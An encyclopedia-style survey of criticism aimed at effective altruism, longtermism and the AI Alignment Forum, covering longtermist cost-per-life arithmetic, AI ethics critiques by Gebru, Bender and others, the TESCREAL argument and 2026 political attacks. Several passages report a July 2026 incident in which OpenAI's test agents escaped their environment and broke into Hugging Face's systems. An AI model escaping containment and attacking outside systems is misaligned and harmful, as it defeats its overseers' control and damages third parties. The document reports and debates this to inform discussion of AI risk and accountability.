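# Criticism of the AI Alignment Forum, Effective Altruism and Longtermism in AI Ethics Debates

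## The communities and how they became a target

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how money and time can do the most good. It overlaps with longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority, and with the rationalist community, which formed around the web forum LessWrong and is centred in the San Francisco Bay Area. People from these circles did much of the early research on whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. Their main worry was existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Many publish on the AI Alignment Forum website.

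Critics think this fairly small group of people has too much influence over AI research, public debate and policy. Some study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, and others are dissenting members of these communities. Since 2025, officials of the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry have joined in, for quite different reasons.

### Founders and overlaps

EA's usual starting point is a 1972 argument by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. Most people agree that you should ruin your clothes to save a drowning child. Singer argued that the same reasoning obliges people to give up larger comforts to save lives abroad, since distance makes no moral difference. According to an AFP history in The Standard, the idea led to two organisations. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to launch GiveWell, which estimates how much good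 charities do per dollar. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give at least 10% of their income. The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011.

In his October 2026 column *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* ("Trump's mistaken war on effective altruism"), Singer recalls that the Oxford students found some charities to be hundreds of times more effective than others. If the gap is that wide, picking the right cause matters more than being generous, which helps explain why the movement ranks causes by cost per life. The philosopher Richard Chappell, an EA proponent, told AFP that the big causes today are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk. He called the last of these, which includes AI, the most controversial.

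The rationalist community grew out of the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. From 2006 to 2009 he wrote a long series of blog posts on probability, bias and clear thinking, and in 2009 he created LessWrong. People who read him on reasoning also encountered his warnings about AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, worked on the risk before most academics took an interest in it.

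Longtermism is a view that a person can hold without joining any group. MacAskill and Ord coined the term around 2017, drawing on earlier work by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Nick Beckstead. The view became central to EA and gave effective altruists a reason to care about AI alignment, the rationalists' main concern.

The communities share many members, but not all. Some rationalists do not call themselves effective altruists, and many effective altruists work on malaria or chicken welfare and have no particular view on AI. The ties among leading figures are very close. Karnofsky once shared a home with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and later married Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and co-founder. Dario Amodei says he is not part of EA. Critics and defenders talk past each other on questions like whether to count him anyway.

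The AI Alignment Forum connects these communities. AI alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals or values their designers or users intend. Habryka (2018), the lead developer of LessWrong, launched the site on 29 October 2018 with the post *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*. It replaced the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a MIRI site that began in about 2015, according to the EA Forum, effective altruism's discussion board. MIRI helped move the old posts to the new site, and the developers thanked EA Grants, an effective altruist fund, among their backers.

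Habryka wanted a place where specialists could talk at a high level while newcomers could still get in. His team's answer was to join the two sites. Every post on the Forum also appears on LessWrong, where anyone can comment, while only approved members post on the Forum directly. It began with 50 to 100 members. By its third birthday several hundred researchers had written about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, according to the site's own FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*

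### The longtermist argument and its arithmetic

Longtermism rests on three premises:

1. Future people count morally, just as people alive today do.
2. There may be very many of them.
3. People alive today can affect how those lives go, or whether they happen at all.

Strong longtermism is the view that the far future should be our foremost concern. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The case for strong longtermism* that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future. They count the far future as starting about a century from now.

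Their most cautious estimate assumes that humanity lasts another million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical mammal species, with ten billion lives per century. That gives 10^14 (a hundred trillion) future people. Their main estimate is 10^24, which allows for space settlement and conscious digital minds.

The claim that we can affect all these people is harder to defend, because the effects of most actions fade over time. Greaves and MacAskill reply by pointing to "persistent states", conditions that the world tends to stay in once it reaches them, most obviously extinction. If we change the chance of ending up in such a state now, the effect does not fade.

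Suppose 10^14 people may yet live, and someone spends $1 billion on lowering the risk of extinction. The cost per expected life saved is $1 billion divided by the product of 10^14 and the reduction in risk. For comparison, GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, updated in September 2025, estimates that four strong health programmes cost $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved, rounded here to $5,000.

| Cut in extinction risk | Expected lives saved | Cost per expected life |
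|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 100,000,000 | $10 |
| 2 in a billion | 200,000 | $5,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 100,000 | $10,000 |

If spending on extinction prevention cuts the risk by one in a million, it saves 500 times as many expected lives per dollar as the health charity. If it cuts the risk by one in a billion, it saves half as many. The two are equal at two in a billion, and nobody can measure the difference between these probabilities for an event that has never happened. Critics therefore challenge the probability estimates, because an error of a factor of a thousand can change where the money goes.

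The published numbers have the same weakness. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction over the coming century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would remove 1% of that risk. The spending would then lower the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000, which works out at $1 per life saved on their cautious estimate of 10^14 future people. On the same estimate, their figures come to about $5,000 per life for pandemic preparedness and more than $3 million for further asteroid detection, compared with about $4,000 for malaria nets. AI is therefore the only one of the three that costs less per life than nets, but they concede that no hard quantitative evidence exists for it. On their larger estimates of the number of future people, all three cost far less per life than nets.

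They list the cost-effectiveness numbers among the weakest points of their case, along with our ignorance of the long-run effects of almost any action and a problem philosophers call fanaticism. The problem arises, for example, in a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. Someone who always follows expected value has to take the gamble because it saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, even though it will almost certainly save no one and the thousand people will die.

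Greaves and MacAskill doubt that the worry defeats their argument. People wear helmets against one-in-a-million risks and nobody calls them fanatics, and a chance of one in 100,000 is ten times as large. They also cite work suggesting that any consistent rule against such gambles has odd results too, such as turning down a vastly larger prize because it is very slightly less likely. They are less sure about individuals. In their example, a $10,000 donation lowers the risk of extinction by one in ten billion, and it is hard to think of an ordinary decision that depends on odds that small.

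### AI safety, AI ethics and the labels people fight over

Most people in this dispute use "AI safety" to mean the research field that grew up around preventing catastrophic harm from advanced AI. AI ethics mainly concerns discrimination, labour, privacy, accountability and concentrated power in the AI systems that companies and governments build and use. Researchers in the two fields can see different problems in the same failure. If a hiring tool keeps rejecting women, a safety researcher might suspect that its developers gave it the wrong objective. Someone in AI ethics would more likely ask who wrote the objective, whose past decisions supplied the data, and why the company needed such a tool.

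*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 AI safety and AI ethics papers from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields. However, the study sorted papers largely by keywords, so its results partly reflect vocabulary. It also counted only conference papers, which excludes preprints and anything that appears solely on the Alignment Forum. Of the researchers with at least two papers, 51% had used the vocabulary of both fields, which suggests that the two communities are not fully separate.

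People often call AI ethics "near-term" and AI safety "long-term". Both labels annoy somebody, and Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, explain why they also confuse. The pair of words mixes up four separate choices:

- whether to study today's systems or much more advanced ones
- whether to study immediate effects or distant ones
- whether to stick to well-understood problems or take on speculative ones
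- whether to look at harms of every size or only at the very largest

Research on how current algorithms might entrench inequality for generations concerns both present systems and distant effects, so neither label fits. This confusion has harmed actual debates. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out in reply that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its arriving soon.

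Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, also note that "near-term" can make people who work on discrimination sound short-sighted, while "long-term" flatters whoever claims it. Both labels are probably inaccurate as well, since bias will persist for the foreseeable future and loss of control over AI could do damage within a decade. A typical "long-term" worry has already occurred. In July 2026, as Singer recounts, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked another company.

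The terms "safety" and "ethics" are misleading too. Wrongful treatment by a biased police algorithm is surely a matter of safety to the person it happens to, and longtermism is itself a position in ethics. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose counting any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety, including work on bias and privacy. They care about the definition because a field's boundary affects who gets funding and whom politicians treat as an expert. Their proposal seems sensible, but a broader name would not by itself change who gets the funding or who is treated as an expert.

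### A theory, a network and a body of research

Complaints about "EA" in AI can concern a moral theory, a social network or a body of research. Critics and defenders often conflate the three, but different evidence bears on each.

Longtermism is a moral theory, so the arguments against it are philosophical, such as those about fanaticism. Even if they refuted it completely, much of the case for AI safety would remain. Greaves and MacAskill assume that spending $1 billion would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000. Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive now, that saves 80,000 expected lives at $12,500 each, which is modestly more than saving a life with malaria nets costs. But if the chance of catastrophe is 5%, the median answer in a survey of AI researchers that they cite, rather than their 0.1%, and the spending reduces it by the same proportion, the cost drops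 to $250 a life, still without counting future people. Both the survey answer and the assumption about what $1 billion can prevent are guesses. Still, AI safety work doesn't need longtermism to justify it if the danger is large and soon, and critics who think the danger is negligible are disputing the forecasts more than the theory.

The network consists of people linked by employers, donors and marriages, so the relevant evidence concerns grants, jobs and conflicts of interest. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who championed EA and was an early investor in Anthropic, went to prison for fraud. His case is a reason to doubt the movement's judgement about its donors, but it has no bearing on estimates of how many people will live in the next million years.

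The research consists of papers and posts with claims that other people can check. A method for catching a deceptive AI system works or fails regardless of who paid for it. The network matters indirectly, because it influences which questions get funded and who reviews the answers. Showing that the network is closed gives outsiders a good reason to check the research more carefully, but it doesn't show that the research is wrong.

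The loudest recent attacks mostly ignore these distinctions. Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report, describes a White House memo accusing effective altruists of preferring to save "shrimp over families". In the same report, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacks a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA-linked organisations. The first complaint is about moral theory and the second is about a network, and neither addresses whether advanced AI is dangerous. Critics on the left ignore the distinctions too. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, treats Anthropic as "basically an EA organization" and EA as a cult, so an objection to either becomes an objection to both.

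### Chronology, 2021 to late 2026

- June 2021: Greaves and MacAskill publish their working paper on strong longtermism.
- December 2021: Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both study existential risk, publish a critique of their own field.
- November 2022: FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, collapses.
- November 2022: *Wired* publishes an essay by the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru against EA's influence on AI safety.
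- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems; AI ethics researchers object to the letter.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within days.
- March 2024: A US judge sentences Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison.
- April 2024: Gebru and Émile P. Torres publish their paper on "TESCREAL", an acronym that groups EA and longtermism with five other movements.
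- October 2025: Sacks accuses Anthropic of using fear to win favourable regulation.
- July 2026: OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.
- 28 July 2026: Some 1,300 AI company employees sign an open letter for a slowdown, by the count in The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile student investigation.
- September 2026: The researcher Jacob Coxon quits Anthropic with a warning about extinction; three days later Amodei publishes an essay calling for slower development.
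- 15 September 2026: Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that senior administration voices have made EA a target.
- 23 September 2026: *Fortune* covers the administration's campaign in a piece by Forlini (2026), *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*.
- 24 September 2026: Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, report an effort to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism".
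- By October 2026: The US Department of War posts the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", as Singer reports.
- Mid-October 2026: Effective altruists meet in New York; the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism later tells AFP that the movement is on the way up again.
- By November 2026: Anthropic lists its shares at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, an opinion piece against the company.

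## The case made by AI ethics researchers

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru did much to shape the AI ethics case against these communities. She co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, when she lost her job after refusing to take her name off a paper about large language models. According to Time, Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). In November 2022, the month FTX collapsed, *Wired* published her article *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, in which she accused the movement of steering AI research and fueling a race to build harmful systems.

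Gebru lost her job over the paper known as "Stochastic Parrots". The phrase comes from her co-author, the linguist Emily Bender, and describes a language model as a program that strings likely words together without understanding them. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, cited the paper in an open letter. The signatories, who included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, wanted AI labs to pause training for six months on any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Three days later Gebru, Bender and their co-authors rejected the letter in a statement published by DAIR (2023).

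They and later critics make four claims, and a reader can accept some of them without the others:

- AI already harms people whom we can name.
- Talk of future machines hides the companies responsible for today's.
- A small, wealthy and unrepresentative group decides what counts as a risk.
- The word "safety" lends legitimacy to the firms building the systems.

### People already harmed

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters. Software had searched 49 million photos and matched his driving licence to footage of a theft that someone else had committed. In February 2023 another false match led to the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, although the thief in the footage was not visibly pregnant. Police held her for eleven hours, during which she began having contractions. Williams and Woodruff are Black, like most people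 in the known cases of false matches.

In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist and DAIR's director of research, discuss these arrests alongside a US Senate forum on AI held in late 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened the forum by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI ends in catastrophe for humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna think such numbers rest on fantasy, and they call the talk of p(doom) "a ruse" that distracts people from daily harms.

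AI ethics researchers cite many other cases. Israeli authorities arrested a Palestinian man in 2017 because Facebook's software had translated his "good morning" as "attack them", and nobody checked with an Arabic speaker. In 2020, an algorithm gave thousands of British students exam grades based partly on how earlier pupils at their schools had done. Teenagers use "undressing" apps to make fake nudes of their classmates. The gravest example is the Israeli military's use of a system called The Gospel to expand its list of targets in Gaza. In many of these cases, people trusted an automated system that someone had oversold, and others were hurt as a result.

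A six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 would not have affected the systems that harmed Williams, Woodruff or the British students. That helps explain why the letter made AI ethics researchers so angry. DAIR listed three harms the letter ignored: companies exploiting workers and taking data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. The complaint about synthetic media is slightly unfair, because FLI called for watermarks on it, and DAIR's statement welcomes that recommendation.

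There is very good evidence that AI harms people now, but individual cases don't show how common the harm is, and they have no bearing on how likely a future catastrophe is. Williams's arrest would be just as wrong if the true probability of an AI catastrophe were 50%. Whether attention to one problem takes attention from the other is a separate empirical question, covered in a later section.

### Who is responsible

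DAIR also objected to FLI's phrase "powerful digital minds". If people see a program as a mind, they may blame it for what it does, when accountability belongs to the people who built it. Bender gave everyday examples in *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, a 2025 KQED podcast interview. People say that AI needs lots of data or that AI is thirsty, which leaves out the companies that want the data and use the water.

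Bender and Hanna would rather drop the term "AI". They consider it a marketing label that covers at least five kinds of automation: making decisions, classifying, recommending, transcribing or translating, and generating text and images. They advise saying "automation" instead and asking what exactly a company is automating. For example, a city council that hears about "AI" for setting bail may think of a fluent chatbot, but a chatbot's fluency doesn't show that a different program can predict who will turn up in court.

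They also treat "doomers" and "boosters" as one camp. Bender told KQED that both groups think AI is imminent and inevitable, and that they disagree only about whether it will kill everyone or solve every problem. Hanna added that the two groups are often the same people. Her example was *AI 2027*, a forecast with two endings, in one of which humanity dies. She said its lead author works at OpenAI, but the author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left the company in 2024.

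Treating the two groups as one seems like a mistake. They may share a forecast, but one wants to stop what the other wants to build, and a call for a pause makes sense only if development is not inevitable. AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, makes a more careful version of the complaint in a position paper. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) describes how people start by treating artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks) as a speculative possibility and end up treating it as a given. Once people take its arrival for granted, they debate how to prepare for it, and citizens never get to ask whether they want it.

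### Who decides what counts as a risk

In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, published an editorial in *Science* called "AI Safety on Whose Terms?". Lazar's summary, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, says they oppose a narrowly technical approach and want "sociotechnical" safety research. Such research examines an AI system together with the institutions and people around it. A technical study of the Williams case would measure how often the face-matching software is wrong. A sociotechnical study would also examine why the detectives didn't admit the mistake until Williams held the printed image next to his face. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* describes such methods as long established in safety engineering.

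The terms matter in law. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which covers discrimination and bias, with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill aimed mainly at mass casualties and huge financial damage. A system could satisfy either one and fail the other. Wang wants people to ask "safety for whom?" because some people face far more danger from AI than others do, though the question can look pointless if the answer is "all of humanity". Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, made the point at the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023 when she asked, of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake pictures, "is that not existential for her?"

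Mike Solana, a vice-president at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, complained in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* that the wider meaning of the term confuses the survival of civilisation with whether an image generator draws enough mechanics in headscarves. He chose an easy target, and the same complaint would be harder to make about Woodruff's eleven hours in custody.

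The critics' complaint is partly about fairness. DAIR agreed with FLI that unelected tech leaders should not make these decisions, but it did not want academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money to make them either. It wanted a say for immigrants facing automated border controls, artists, gig workers, and the people who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering chatbot output. Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the paper, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

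The complaint is also about knowledge. Bender argued on KQED that people who never suffer from a technology tend to be less well informed about it. Hanna cited *Gender Shades*, a study by Gebru and Joy Buolamwini that found facial analysis systems did far worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. She also mentioned airport scanners that flag transgender passengers' bodies as anomalies. Engineers who have never had trouble with a scanner could easily miss such faults.

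One reply to this criticism is that a group's make-up does not show that its conclusion is false. Showing that catastrophe from AI is unlikely requires disputing the forecasts. But a narrow group may still fail to notice harms that people outside it already suffer. Narrow membership is therefore weak evidence that the safety community's beliefs are wrong, but stronger evidence that it has overlooked something.

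Even a safety researcher, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, has given a formal argument for including more people. In a talk reported in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024), he presented a result he proved with Simon Zhuang. Suppose someone cares about several things and gives an optimising system a goal that covers only some of them. Under mild assumptions, the system eventually makes that person arbitrarily worse off, because it keeps taking resources from whatever the goal leaves out.

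Hadfield-Menell then replaced the one person with many, each of whom cares about something different. For example, if drivers, cyclists and pedestrians each have ten metres of a wide street, a planning system that maximises the space for drivers and cyclists would give them fifteen metres each, and pedestrians would lose the pavement they had before.

Audience members questioned how well this applies to real systems, because the proof assumes that the things people care about are independent. Where interests rise and fall together, leaving a group out may do it little harm. For example, an all-male panel that prevented human extinction would save women too. The argument applies better where interests diverge, such as when a city decides how many false arrests to tolerate.

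Two experiments in the same report tested whether it matters who helps write a chatbot's rules. Researchers at Google DeepMind held focus groups with people from four groups marginalised in the United States, and the resulting rules differed in important ways from those developers had written. Anthropic asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to vote on principles for a chatbot and propose their own, and the public's list differed significantly from the company's. Only Anthropic's experiment compared models' behaviour. The model trained on the public's list performed just as well as the one trained on the company's and showed less bias on a standard test, though the difference was fairly small.

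### Safety as a credential

Some people at the workshop doubted that such an exercise could be legitimate when a leading AI developer runs it. Several critics have the same worry about safety work in general. In May 2023, more than 350 people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (Goudarzi, 2023). They included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who were both building the technology.

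Bender and Hanna think warnings that AI might end the world work as advertising, because they make the product seem very powerful. Mitchell said the pause letter's story about AI "benefits the supporters of FLI", and Reuters noted that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute (FLI).

Loi and colleagues argue that the arrangement would suit a company because its profits are safe if superintelligent AI stays under control, and no longer matter if the AI escapes control and kills everyone. A company can therefore discuss extinction without hurting its business, which is not true of, for example, the environmental damage from its data centres. It can fund safety research, look responsible and avoid answering for more immediate harms.

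This is clever, but it omits cases in which a system escapes control and does damage without killing anyone, which can still be costly for a company. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. About a week after OpenAI admitted it, Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, published an open letter to Congress criticising the lack of enforceable legal standards for such tests.

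The position paper's evidence that speculative risks crowd out others inside the companies is also thin. It comes from job advertisements at OpenAI and Anthropic in late August 2025, among which Loi and colleagues found few research jobs on the effects of AI on society. They accept that both firms are right to prioritize tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers.

The advertising theory also doesn't easily explain why people with no product to sell, such as the emeritus professor Geoffrey Hinton, signed the extinction statement. But the critics' argument doesn't depend on the danger being fake. A company can use a true warning to improve its image, just as an oil company can run sincere advertisements about climate change.

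### What they want instead

The critics agree about present harms and corporate responsibility. They are much further apart on long-term risk.

| Critics | View of long-term AI risk | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| DAIR | A fantasy that distracts from exploitation | Labels on synthetic media; disclosure of training data and model design; companies answerable for what their products put out |
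| Lazar and Nelson | Too narrow when treated as a technical problem | Research on AI as part of a wider social system |
| Bender and Hanna | Science fiction, and another kind of hype | Precise language; limits on automation; organised labour; ridicule |
| Loi and colleagues | Serious, but AGI should not be the sole focus | Assessments of effects on fundamental rights; local investigations; safeguards for an uncertain future |

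Gebru's alternative is an institution, DAIR, which Time describes as combining research with community building in a way that is rare at large technology companies.

Bender and Hanna go furthest in rejecting the technology. Bender told KQED that she sees no reasonable use for chatbots like ChatGPT, although automatic transcription can be acceptable if the user checks the result and the makers treated their workers decently. Besides chatbots' errors, she objects that they blend their sources together. Someone who looks up a symptom with an ordinary search engine can tell the Mayo Clinic from a discussion forum, and might meet fellow patients on the forum, but a chatbot user can do neither. Bender and Hanna do have one long-term concern, climate change. In a passage quoted by the magazine Eye, they say they would expect people who care about humanity's future to be fighting for decarbonisation,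 and complain that they see a rush towards larger models that use more energy. netwars' review of their book, *The AI Con* (2025), also describes them as wanting to move away from speculative risks.

AlgorithmWatch accepts the longtermist premise that future people matter and is willing to borrow forecasting methods. It objects to longtermists' expected-value calculations, in which even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any present wrong. Loi and colleagues argue that rights limit what anyone may do to a person, so large benefits elsewhere cannot make up for violating them. They conclude that real dialogue is impossible as long as longtermists use this method. That may be true of strong longtermists, but not of people who work on AI safety because they fear for those alive today.

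Loi and colleagues also make an argument that longtermists could accept on their own terms. Human rights violations may weaken democracy, weak democracies may fail to cooperate, and countries that can't cooperate may be unable to deal with a threat to everyone's survival. They think this path to collapse is about as plausible as one through misaligned AI, but admit that it would take empirical research to show that longtermists neglect such risks. If they are right, protecting rights now also reduces existential risk.

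Lazar and Nelson have had the most visible effect on safety researchers. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) builds on their editorial. Its co-authors include Victoria Krakovna, listed under FLI, and David Krueger of Cambridge, both well known in AI safety. The paper reports "significant overlap" in what the different groups want from AI and proposes starting research there.

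### After the Hugging Face attack

The hacking attack of July 2026 tested the critics' claims about hype and responsibility. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reported that OpenAI said two of its most capable models were responsible. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called it the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system planning and carrying out such an attack, and complained that few people seemed ready to face its implications. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

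Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks the headlines about rogue machines were misleading. She is now at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. In an interview broadcast in September, PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), she blamed OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering practices that would have prevented the incident. On the AI Now Institute's page about the interview, she says that calling the models autonomous is "a convenient framing" that excuses OpenAI and makes its products look powerful. The letter that Public Citizen published likewise stresses that the company set the system's objectives and controlled the safeguards.

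Khlaaf argues persuasively that OpenAI was at fault. It designed the test, and saying that the models "went rogue" does not change that. But poor containment matters much more when the agents can get out and break into another company. Her account explains why nothing stopped them, but it doesn't explain away what they then managed to do, which is what worries safety researchers.

*"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile blog review of Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con*, complains that the book describes AI roughly as it was in 2020. Bender and Hanna finished it in late 2024 and could not have known what AI would be able to do in 2026. Even so, the criticism is awkward for them because Bender often mocks "citations to the future", her term for excusing a product's faults by pointing to what it will do later, and some of those later abilities have now arrived. It is still possible to doubt that language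 models understand anything, but much harder to call their abilities imaginary.

The critics show little sign of having changed their minds. NeoTeo's *Timnit Gebru says AI doom talk can obscure today's harms* (September 2026) reports that Gebru still argues that stories about extinction can distract from present harms and human accountability. Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, introduces his November interview with her by asking whether the apocalyptic story is a marketing scheme for seizing resources and power. In the interview, Gebru criticises the environmental impact of data centres, which she says are not really necessary. Khlaaf's reading of the attack also fits what DAIR wrote about builders and accountability in 2023.

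Their potential allies may have moved further. In September the writer Jasmine Sun said on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that the American left "got over its distrust of AI safety", and she gave Senator Bernie Sanders much of the credit. This is one observer's impression. She said that people were already furious about data centres when they heard the news about the agents, and that the two grievances merged.

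## The TESCREAL argument and its critics

TESCREAL stands for seven movements and beliefs with followers in Silicon Valley: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist, introduced the acronym in 2023. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they coined it while Torres was curating a series on eugenics for the website. Their paper, *The TESCREAL bundle*, appeared in the online journal *First Monday* in April 2024.

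Gebru's earlier essay had attacked effective altruism's influence on AI safety. The paper has a larger aim, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* describes as explaining how AGI became a dominant goal in AI at all. Gebru and Torres argue in five steps:

1. AGI has no defined scope, so engineers cannot test it for safety as they test a product with a specific use.
2. People want to build it anyway because of seven overlapping ideologies.
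3. Those ideologies grew out of the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century.
4. The eugenicists' prejudices, including racism, ableism and sexism, remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. The resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" helps their makers evade accountability.
5. Researchers should therefore work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols.

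The paper's final recommendation depends only on its claim about testing, so a reader who accepts that claim can accept the recommendation without having any opinion about eugenics. The history in between is meant to explain why so many people in the field want AGI regardless.

### Testing a system with no defined task

To test a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, a tester can collect X-rays from patients whose diagnosis is known, count the program's mistakes, and state which patients and X-ray machines the result applies to. Nobody can write such a test plan for a system that is supposed to do almost anything, because nobody can list what people will use it for.

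AGI also lacks an agreed definition, which is a separate problem. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart found that existing definitions rest on incompatible values and assumptions. A better definition won't remove the difficulty of testing, which comes from open-ended uses. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Even if everyone adopted that definition, testers would still have to cover most of the jobs in the economy. A chatbot that nobody calls AGI already has too many uses to test them all.

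Others reject AGI as a goal for reasons unrelated to the history of eugenics. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) doubt that even humans are truly general and call AGI a flawed concept even in its most coherent form. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, is a co-author. However, their title shows that they still want superhuman systems, rather than the modest engineering that Gebru and Torres have in mind.

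One good objection to the claim about testing is that a defined task doesn't make a system safe. The software that led to Robert Williams's arrest had a single, clearly defined task: matching faces. The narrow scope did make such faults measurable. Buolamwini and Gebru could measure them in *Gender Shades* because everyone knew what a correct answer looked like.

The other objection is that partial tests are still useful. Companies can check whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and refuse to release it if it does. We also let doctors practise without testing them on every possible patient, relying on exams, supervised training and the threat of being sued. But we have long experience of how doctors fail, and a doctor can't work in a million places at once, as a model can. Testing can also be unsafe in itself. During one test, OpenAI's agents broke out and into Hugging Face's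 systems.

Gebru and Torres's claim that general AI systems "cannot be tested" is too strong, because tests can reveal that such a system is dangerous. The weaker claim that no existing test can show one to be safe holds up well. It is the best-supported part of their paper, and many AI safety researchers would agree with it, including some whom the paper criticizes. Yudkowsky, whom Gebru and Torres count among the TESCREALists, wants research stopped largely because he thinks nobody could correct a fatal mistake after discovering it.

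### Seven ideologies and the people who connect them

| Ideology | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to live much longer and to enhance their bodies and minds. |
| Extropianism | Humanity should expand without fixed limits, settling space and creating new kinds of minds. |
| Singularitarianism | Superhuman intelligence is coming fairly soon and will transform the world. |
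| Cosmism | Intelligent life should merge with its technology and spread through the universe. |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better and should act on the results. |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. |
| Longtermism | Positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. |

Several of these overlap by definition. Ozy Brennan, a writer in the effective altruist and rationalist communities, calls cosmism a near-synonym for extropianism.

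Much of the case for treating the seven ideologies as a bundle is that some people belong to several of them. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, wrote for the extropians' email list, and later developed some of longtermism's main arguments. Yudkowsky was on the same email list before he founded LessWrong. Ben Goertzel, who did much to popularise the term "AGI", also wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*.

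Funding and books also connect the groups. Peter Thiel funded Yudkowsky's institute and was an early investor in DeepMind, now Google's main AI lab. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, called MacAskill's book on longtermism "a close match for my philosophy".

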